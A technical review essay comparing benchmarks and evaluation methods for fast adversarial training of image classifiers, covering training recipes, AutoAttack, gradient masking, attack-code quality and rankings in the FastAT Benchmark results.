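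The paper doesn't give ε or explain how Pan and Yao chose the values in each method.yaml. The missing explanation is the more serious omission because they helped develop several of the methods being compared, and developers usually know which settings suit their own methods. These methods include LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), and three that start from universal perturbations, which are single changes meant to fool the model on many images. There is no sign that Pan and Yao favoured their own methods, but a stated procedure for choosing the values would make this easier to check.

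Fixing the number of epochs does not fix the amount of computation either. N-FGSM could train for about 358 epochs on CIFAR-10 in the time PGD-AT needs for 100. The extra epochs might not help much because of robust overfitting, but for methods designed to be fast, a comparison at equal training time seems at least as relevant as one at equal epochs.

### Libraries that leave more to the user

Other shared codebases make controlled comparisons possible without enforcing them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, released a training library called *MAIR*, in which the main commands look like this (abridged):

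```
trainer = AT(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=10)
trainer.setup(optimizer="SGD(lr=0.1, momentum=0.9)", n_epochs=200)
trainer.fit(train_loader)
```

AT is MAIR's name for PGD-AT. To compare it with TRADES, a user replaces AT with TRADES in the first line and leaves the other two lines unchanged. But the user can just as easily change the learning rate in the second line, and then the comparison is no longer controlled. The codebase for *Fast-BAT*, another fast method, is designed to give users as much flexibility as possible, including over optimisers, schedules and whole training recipes.

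thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, from a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, is mainly a library for testing image classifiers and object detectors against attacks. It also provides robust training, trained checkpoints and support for training on several machines. Its overview prescribes no common training recipe, so it does more to standardise tests than to standardise training.

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides ImageNet training scripts with standard settings. The scripts use one recipe for convolutional networks such as ResNets and another for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

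| Setting | FastAT Benchmark | EasyRobust, convolutional | EasyRobust, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Epochs | 100 | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Label smoothing | 0.4 | none | 0.1 |

One training recipe could not reasonably suit both transformers and convolutional networks. For example, AdamW is standard for transformers, but Pang and colleagues found that it lowered PGD-AT's accuracy by about six points on a ResNet-18.

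Mao and colleagues claim that EasyRobust's standard settings make comparisons between methods clear and fair. Their table of adversarial results is not a good test of this claim, because every model they trained for it used plain adversarial training. For rival methods they downloaded finished models, since retraining on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. Their ResNet-50 scored 6.3 points higher under AutoAttack than one trained with Free-AT, but different training settings could explain some of that gap. A comparison with another library gives better evidence that the code is sound. When both libraries trained a ResNet-50 with the same method, robust accuracy was 34.90% with EasyRobust and 34.96% with the other.

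Mao and colleagues also compare methods for coping with natural changes to images, such as blur and bad weather. For these methods, they depart from the standard recipe to match each method's official version. AugMix, which mixes several distortions of an image, trains for 180 epochs. DeepAugment triples the training set, so it trains for 30 epochs, which give as many updates as the usual 90. Mao and colleagues call this comparison fair too, but here they mean that each method gets settings chosen for it rather than the same settings as the others.

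### One recipe or separate tuning?

The choice between these two kinds of fairness can decide which method wins. Suppose methods A and B have the following robust accuracies at three learning rates (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 49% |

A benchmark that fixes the learning rate at 0.1 ranks method A two points above method B, while one that fixes it at 0.05 ranks B four points above A. Both benchmarks are fully controlled and correctly run. If each method uses its own best learning rate, B wins by one point.

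MAIR's published CIFAR-10 results contain a real reversal of this kind, though with different shared settings. Some of its models were trained with extra data and some with adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small changes to its own weights. TRADES beats PGD-AT under AutoAttack by 0.4 to 0.8 points on all three networks tested when neither addition is used, but PGD-AT leads on all three by 0.1 to 0.9 points when both are. These gaps are small, but chance is a less likely explanation because the order changes on every network.

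Another MAIR result shows a risk of using shared recipes. MART on a WRN-34-10 with one of the additions has exactly 10.00% accuracy under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, the same as guessing among ten classes. MART trained normally on the other two networks with the same addition. The WRN-34-10 run evidently failed, so its score is almost no evidence of how good MART can be on that network.

There are still good arguments for using a single recipe. It takes little compute, is easy for others to check, and gives researchers few chances to tune their own method more than its rivals. It also shows how well a method works without tuning, which matters to users who don't plan to tune.

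The main objection to shared settings is that they may favour the methods used to develop them. Pang and colleagues arrived at much of their advice by training PGD-AT, so a recipe that follows it may favour PGD-AT and similar methods. They also warned that benchmarking methods with their released code can hide real improvements when the settings are poor. A shared recipe that doesn't suit a new method could do the same.

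In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), researchers at Université Laval, Mila and Thales tuned the training settings separately for each combination of network and loss. They studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on a large dataset learns to be robust on a smaller one. For each combination, they searched for good learning rates and weight decays, and decided whether the learning rate should decline over time. They criticised three earlier benchmarks for using one combination of settings throughout. CTBench, a benchmark of certified training, also tunes each method separately.

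To tune the combinations equally, they gave each one 140 minutes on one GPU, on the grounds that practitioners also have limited computing time. Giving each the same number of trials would have used far more computation on the largest networks, which have about 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. With a time limit, a slow network gets fewer trials, so it may end up with worse settings.

Methods can also differ in how many settings they have. TRADES has a weight on its stability term, and PGD-AT has no equivalent setting. The researchers fixed this weight at 1, arguing that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. I disagree, because the adjustable weight is part of what TRADES offers, and the original TRADES paper used 6 for its main CIFAR-10 model.

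TRADES still took the first ten places in the ranking for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, but the restriction may have made its lead look smaller than it was.

Tuning also adds noise. The researchers compared settings by their loss on a quarter of the validation images. The smallest validation set has 252 satellite and aerial photographs, so a quarter is just 63 images, few enough that a setting can come out best by chance.

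### What tuning would cost

The *Guide* project used about seven GPU-years, but only one went on the final results. About six went on prototypes, side experiments and early results, so separate tuning may be less prohibitive than the total suggests.

Tuning takes much less compute in a benchmark of small networks. Going by Pan and Yao's reported times, running all 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours. Twenty tuning trials per method would take about 350 hours, roughly as long as all the training runs in the existing benchmark. Tiny-ImageNet would take more than two months on one GPU, although stopping unpromising trials early would shorten this considerably.

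The weight-decay results of Pang and colleagues suggest that not tuning settings for each method can easily bias a comparison by more than the gaps between good methods. A one-point lead under a shared recipe is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, but a ten-point lead would probably remain after tuning.

Tuning the learning rate and weight decay on CIFAR-10, with equal computing time for each method, seems well worth two more weeks on one GPU. A benchmark could publish the tuned scores next to the shared-recipe ones, so that users without the resources to tune would still know which method works best untuned.

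## How are attacks and measures standardised?

Training every method in the same way still leaves the choice of attack, which can change the result just as much, as the *PRBench* scores for MART showed. The effect is larger for two single-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark. SSAT came out of an analysis of catastrophic overfitting, while FGSM-RS-CS aims to make training converge more smoothly. Pan and Yao report these results for them on CIFAR-10:

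| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.99% | 53.12% | 48.64% |

The methods are 1.6 points apart under PGD-10 and 10.3 points apart under AutoAttack. With only the PGD-10 result, a reader could reasonably prefer SSAT for its extra four points of clean accuracy, but the AutoAttack result makes SSAT hard to recommend. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap, since the standard deviations over three training runs were 1.6 and 0.4 points. Running PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem, because SSAT's accuracy fell by less than one point from PGD-10 to PGD-50 and by thirteen points from PGD-50 to AutoAttack.

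### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because many published robust accuracies were too high. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, its usual loss function, and reliance on one kind of attack.

Their replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, which is 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the shorter later ones refine the result. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six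 versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy loss for all of them. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

AutoAttack runs APGD with two different losses because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.84, which leaves the attack a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the model's predictions, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero.

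The second APGD attack avoids this with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant with a slightly different denominator that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

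The third attack, FAB, instead searches for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, and it succeeds if that change fits within ε. It also targets nine classes in turn, which takes much less computation than finding gradients for every class when a dataset has hundreds. The last attack, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients and can query the model up to 5,000 times for each image.

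An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the PGD-AT model of Rice et al. and for defences by Atzmon et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. The budget is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
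| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For the PGD-AT model, the DLR attack alone gives almost the same result as all four attacks together. Each of the other models would look much more robust than it is if tested with only the wrong attack. Atzmon's model has the scaling problem described above. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

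AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, dataset and norm, so researchers don't have to tune the attack against their own defence, which they have little reason to do well. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported for all but one. For 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the one exception, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

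### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they no longer point an attacker towards harmful changes that exist. Two causes are the zero gradients and randomness that RobustBench's entry rules exclude. A third, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one year's ICLR conference that were claimed, without proof, to be secure against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

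Xiao's defence deliberately makes gradients less useful to an attacker. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. For example, if a layer with outputs 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 keeps only one, it passes on (5.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 5.1, the layer passes on (0, 5.1, 0), and the outputs of later layers change abruptly. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump because the second output was set to zero there. Random search can still find such jumps, which explains why Square Attack, a random search method, did best against this model.

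Masking can also arise by accident, for example when catastrophic overfitting leaves a model with a sharply curved loss surface. A large gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is therefore a warning sign of masking. SSAT's gap is consistent with accidental masking, but it could also come from the weakness of the cross-entropy loss, and Pan and Yao do not report which part of AutoAttack caused the gap.

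There is no dependable checklist for detecting gradient masking. Researchers often check a defence for five typical symptoms and treat their absence as proof that it does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this test cannot be conclusive because the symptoms do not cover every case.

### Why a fixed test needs adaptive attacks beside it

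Researchers can overfit to AutoAttack without meaning to. If a team tries fifty variants of a method and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, it selects for robustness but also for variants whose weaknesses AutoAttack happens to miss.

A new defence can also break an assumption built into the test. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that give a ten-class network twenty outputs, one for each real class and one for its "dummy" partner. Each defence trains the network to label an unaltered image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". The program then converts "dummy cat" back into "cat" before giving its final answer.

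AutoAttack tries to push the correct class's score below that of another output. If an attacked image of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 2.5 for dummy cat and 1.0 for dog, AutoAttack has met this goal, but the final answer is still "cat" because the defence counts dummy cat as cat. The answer changes only if the dog score exceeds both cat scores, so DAWA attacks the two together. A leading defence of this type had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA.

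DAWA is an adaptive attack, meaning it is designed for a particular defence. Some techniques for building such attacks are widely useful. One is to compute gradients through a smooth substitute, as in the attack on MeanSparse. Another is to average the gradient over many runs when the model is random.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of every one, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the failed ones. They were close to plain gradient descent but used a loss that better matched the attacker's goal. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

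If an expert designs a separate attack for each method in a benchmark, the scores depend partly on the effort and skill behind each attack, and the comparison is no longer controlled. This problem is less serious for adversarial training than for defences in general. Many of the thirteen defences added unusual components to the network or processed its inputs, whereas the methods in the FastAT Benchmark change only the training and leave an ordinary ResNet, the kind of model AutoAttack handles best. A sensible compromise would be to run AutoAttack on every method, then design adaptive attacks for the top few and for any method with a suspicious gap between its PGD and AutoAttack results.

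### The CR attack

AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on one GPU to test the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's faster alternative, the CR attack, is the third attack in the FastAT Benchmark, and Pan and Yao helped to develop it.

The main idea is to let the search leave the budget for a while. With ε = 8/255, the attack on one target class goes as follows:

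1. For the first ten steps, each 4/255 long, pixels may move by up to 12/255.
2. For the next ten, the limit is 8/255 again.
3. For one step it tightens to 4/255, which pulls the search back towards the original image, and then it returns to 8/255 for nine more.
4. The step size halves to 2/255 and the cycle repeats with limits of 10/255, 8/255 and 6/255. There are five such cycles, with the step size halving each time.

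The attack can move beyond the true budget during its search, which is meant to help it escape places where every small move within the budget lowers the loss. After every step, the program clips a copy of the image to the true budget and stops the attack if the model misclassifies the copy.

On 95 of 105 RobustBench models, Pan and colleagues' attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On average it needed 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. Like AutoAttack, it uses fixed settings. But it is a single gradient-based method, whereas AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so can still work when they are unreliable. RobustBench's entry rules exclude many models with masked gradients, so those 105 models are a rather favourable test for a gradient-based attack.

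In the FastAT results on CIFAR-10, average scores under AutoAttack and CR are within 0.2 points of each other for 20 of the 21 methods. The exception is ELLE, whose scores varied widely between runs and averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack and 39.77% under CR. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with two normal runs, scoring about 47% under both attacks, and one collapsed run, scoring about 3% under AutoAttack and 25% under CR. On CIFAR-100, NuAT, another unstable method, scored three points higher under CR than under AutoAttack. CR therefore looks like a good substitute for AutoAttack while a method is under development, but it seems least reliable on collapsed models, where reliability matters most for a fast-training benchmark.

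### Robustness over many budgets

All the scores so far use one budget, and how robust a method looks can depend on which budget is used. Croce and Hein tested JEM-10, a model that classified 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 47.97% at a budget of 4/255 but 9.92% at 8/255.

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε, so no single ε has to be chosen. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), Dong and colleagues used such curves to compare models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). The curves of two methods may cross, which a single score cannot show. For example, if method A has 62% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, while method B has 58% and 44%, A is better against the weaker attacker and B against the stronger one.

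A curve can also expose a faulty attack. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so robust accuracy should eventually reach zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is broken. However, Cinà and colleagues point out that people have to compare curves by eye, and that differences in clean accuracy make this harder.

### AttackBench and the quality of attack code

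Errors in attack code are more dangerous than errors in training code. A training bug usually makes a method look worse, so its developers look for it, whereas an attack bug makes every model look more robust, and a researcher who is pleased with the result has no reason to investigate. Sharing the attack code does not solve this, because a bug in it can affect everyone who uses it. DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, drew heavy criticism for implementation flaws.

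AttackBench compares implementations of attacks instead of models. Cinà and colleagues gathered 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and from the original code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns correct predictions and zero gradients so that the attack can't progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, since some implementations return only the last one they tried.

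For every image, the benchmark records the smallest successful change that each attack found. Attacks that need a fixed ε, such as PGD, run repeatedly with larger and smaller values to find the smallest that works. Taking the best result from any attack on each image then gives the robustness curve of an ideal combined attack. An attack's optimality on one model shows how close it comes to that ideal:

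optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the curves of the tested attack and the combined one. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 in units of 1/255, so ρ · ε₀ is 9. If the combined attack has an area of 4 and the tested attack has 5, the tested attack's optimality is (9 − 5) / (9 − 4), or 80%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality over all models.

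On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets, the two best attacks were the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD, which scored 97.6% and 97.5%. This supports AutoAttack's reliance on them. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does.

The same attack often scored very differently in different libraries. APGD's optimality was 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in a library called ART. With L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default where the original makes one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. It might well have caught up with a higher limit on passes, so the ranking partly reflects default settings. On ImageNet, however, the original code scored only 39.1% with L-infinity budgets, compared with 97% for a library called AdvLib,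 which uses the DLR loss by default.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. For example, the original code of an attack called BB crashes unless every image starts out misclassified, TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool can fail on a batch because of one image's label, and Foolbox's FMN attack crashes with one type of budget. Crashes like these are hard to miss, so they do less harm than a poor default setting, which produces a robust accuracy that is too high but still plausible.

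### Cost, spread and the Pareto frontier

Fast methods also have to be judged on the computing resources they use, so Pan and Yao record training time and peak memory. Training time depends on the GPU and on how well the code has been optimised, so it can be compared fairly only within one codebase on one kind of machine. Peak memory determines whether a method can run on a given card at all. FGSM-PGI, which saves gradients, needs 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, while plain FGSM needs 4.56 GB, so only plain FGSM will run on a 16 GB card with the standard settings.

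A large standard deviation over three seeds is a good sign that a method is unstable, but it doesn't show how the individual runs turned out. If ELLE's runs did score 47%, 47% and 3%, its average of 32% isn't close to any of them. With only three runs, a benchmark could report every score.

When measures conflict, a Pareto frontier shows which methods remain reasonable choices. A method is on the frontier unless some other method is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The table has four of the CIFAR-10 results:

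| Method | Training time | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 s | 48.64% | 80.54% |
| SSAT | 2,121 s | 38.33% | 84.80% |
| PGD-AT | 6,954 s | 44.33% | 85.35% |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.49% | 82.36% |

FGSM-RS-CS trains faster than both SSAT and plain PGD-AT and has higher AutoAttack accuracy. If only those two measures count, the choice is between FGSM-RS-CS and averaged PGD-AT, which is the most robust method. Averaged PGD-AT gains 1.85 points of robust accuracy over FGSM-RS-CS but takes almost four times as long to train.

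When clean accuracy is added as a third measure, all four methods are on the frontier. SSAT rejoins because the only method with better clean accuracy takes three times as long, and plain PGD-AT because it has the highest clean accuracy. Each extra measure can add methods to the frontier, so being Pareto-optimal on six or seven measures means very little. Noise can also add methods, since a slower method joins the frontier if it is 0.1 points more robust, even if another three seeds would reverse the order.

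Users can narrow the choice by setting limits on some measures. Someone who needs at least 82% clean accuracy and can train for two hours would choose averaged PGD-AT from this table. If they can train for only one hour, SSAT is the only option left, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 38.33%, which might be low enough to justify training for a second hour.

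## What did a controlled comparison of fast methods find?

Pan and Yao trained nineteen fast methods with the same recipe. Under AutoAttack, none matched averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although the best came within half a point in less than half the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, one fast method, LIET, matched averaged PGD-AT. The gaps among the fast methods were much larger, and several that did well on CIFAR-10 did badly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

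### How the methods try to prevent collapse

Most fast methods either move the starting point of the training step or penalise the network for a sharply curved loss surface.

FGSM-RS (the method of Wong and colleagues) and N-FGSM both use random starts. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains that N-FGSM uses stronger noise and does not clip the total perturbation. If the noise can reach 16/255 and the step is 8/255, a pixel can end up 24/255 from its original value, three times the usual budget of 8/255.

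FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP select the attack's starting point more carefully. FGSM-PGI saves gradients from earlier epochs and uses them to continue the earlier attack, so one step gives some of the benefit of several PGD steps. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation instead, and needs about a quarter as much memory as FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet (4.58 GB).

GradAlign and ELLE penalise curvature directly. GradAlign penalises differences between input gradients, and reducing that penalty requires computing how the gradients themselves depend on the weights, which takes a lot of computation. ELLE avoids that calculation by comparing losses. If the loss is 1.0 at one point and 3.0 at another, it would be 2.0 halfway between them if it changed linearly. If the actual loss there is 2.6, ELLE bases its penalty on the squared difference, 0.36.

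NuAT penalises the network for giving different outputs on the original and altered images. It puts the differences for a batch into a matrix, with one row per image, and takes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two images whose outputs move by 3 and 4 units, the norm is 5 if they move in the same direction and 7 if they move at right angles. GAT, an earlier method from the same group, uses Euclidean distance instead.

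LIET is based on a different explanation of the collapse. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the perturbation depends on that label. A network can learn to identify the label from the perturbation instead of recognising the object, which would explain why collapsed models can be more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that, after a collapse, this label information can transfer from one image to another. LIET measures each class's perturbation pattern on a plain grey image. Before each training step, it randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for the image's class, so the pattern no longer reliably indicates the label.

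*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) makes a similar argument. It compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a model has learned to respond to with a particular answer, and attributes catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions in single-step attacks. General remedies were unreliable in its experiments. With an L2 penalty on the weights, the model still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping the weights helped, but the collapse could still return at any point.

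Many methods combine several of these ideas. LIET, for example, also penalises differences between the outputs on original and altered images. The benchmark compares complete methods, so we can't tell from it whether LIET's score comes from removing label information or from this penalty.

### Robustness and training time

The table gives the average AutoAttack accuracy and standard deviation over three runs, with the training time in seconds.

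| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, averaged | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 3,092 | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,344 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 2,657 | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 |
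| FGSM-UAP | 49.44 ± 0.14% | 2,552 | 25.84 ± 0.24% | 2,663 | 18.90 ± 0.28% | 10,994 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,613 | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 2,063 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 2,066 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 2,935 | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 19,270 |

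On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD-AT leads LIET by 0.50 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so the lead is probably real. Its 0.26-point lead on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence, at about twice the standard error. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads by only 0.11 points, about one standard error. Pan and Yao write that LIET surpasses averaged PGD-AT there, but it is safer to call the two methods level. LIET is still the better choice for most users of that dataset, because it takes 40% as long as averaged PGD-AT.

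N-FGSM offers a good tradeoff between training time and robust accuracy for such a simple method. On Tiny-ImageNet, it trains in 29% of the time averaged PGD-AT takes and loses one point of robust accuracy, although on CIFAR-10 it loses 2.7 points. GradAlign is hard to justify on Tiny-ImageNet, where it takes longer than PGD-AT and scores almost two points lower.

The better methods also tend to succeed on the same images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared sixteen models that had not collapsed, using 500 validation images. The models' rankings of the images by difficulty had an average Kendall's τ of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. Ranking the images by difficulty without an attack gave 0.79, so much of the agreement reflects ordinary difficulty. Choosing between two methods with similar scores therefore makes little difference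 to which images the model gets right under attack.

### Two versions of the baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation. On the CIFAR datasets, this depends on which of their two PGD-AT rows is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, fifteen of the nineteen fast methods beat the row labelled "PGD-AT" (44.33%), but none beats the row with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, thirteen beat the first row and none beats the second. On Tiny-ImageNet, for which the benchmark paper has results for eighteen fast methods, eleven beat the first row and one beats the second.

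The memory figures suggest that plain PGD-AT was trained without weight averaging, although the paper states that every method uses it. Averaging keeps a second copy of the weights in memory, and plain PGD-AT uses 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while every other method, including plain FGSM training, uses at least 1.39 GB. The same 0.09 GB gap appears on Tiny-ImageNet. This is good evidence but not proof, and the configuration file for plain PGD-AT should settle the question.

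On CIFAR-10, LIET is 5.7 points ahead of plain PGD-AT but half a point behind the averaged version. The benchmark supports the claim that fast methods come close to PGD-AT with much less computation, but not that they are clearly more robust.

### Collapses hidden by averaging

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because the method often ends with robust accuracy near zero. Pan retrained it with the benchmark's recipe and a perturbation budget of 8/255, saving both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. The current weights collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 in all three runs. Their accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% under PGD-10 throughout.

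Pan also tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Moving along this line changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore provides almost no signal for returning to the robust weights. Averaging helps because the average moves slowly and, in this case, had not yet caught up with the current weights.

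This protection appears to be weaker on harder data. In the benchmark's released training curves, the current weights collapsed in eleven CIFAR-10 runs. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights also collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing. A method whose CIFAR-10 score depends partly on averaging may therefore do much worse on CIFAR-100.

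This is a good reason for someone training a model to use averaging, which added about 1% to PGD-AT's training time on CIFAR-10. But it makes the benchmark's standard deviations a poor guide to stability, because three similar scores can come from runs in which the current weights collapsed. Three runs are also very few, since a method that collapses half the time has a one-in-eight chance of completing all three without collapsing.

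Training code can detect some collapses before they happen. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to make each adversarial image with the gradient at that image. Training already computes nearly all of this, so the check adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about fifty batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Pan saw a related measure decline over the 200 to 300 batches before a collapse, but found no reliable warning in measurements taken once per epoch.

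SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses this information to choose its step length. The longest step allowed is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a base length and v is close to 1 when the loss surface is nearly straight. The limit is ten times α₀ at v = 0.9 but only twice α₀ at v = 0.5. SORA then picks a random length below the limit for each pixel. The FastAT tables don't include SORA, so we can't tell from them how it compares with LIET under the same recipe.

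### Do the rankings hold on harder datasets?

Pan and Yao write that the relative rankings are "broadly preserved across datasets", while acknowledging that some methods degrade more sharply on harder ones. Spearman's rank correlation provides a simple test. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n methods and no ties, the formula is:

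ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The benchmark paper reports AutoAttack scores on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet for twenty methods, counting the two versions of PGD-AT separately. Ranking the methods by average score on each dataset gives squared rank differences that sum to 758. The Spearman correlation is therefore 1 − 4,548/7,980, or 0.43, which is too low to call the rankings broadly preserved. The same calculation gives 0.64 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.84 between CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The rankings on the two harder datasets are therefore mostly similar, and the CIFAR-10 ranking differs more from both.

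Four methods account for 674 of the 758. Their ranks among the twenty are:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ELLE | 20 | 16 | 7 |
| GAT | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| FGSM-PCO | 10 | 17 | 19 |

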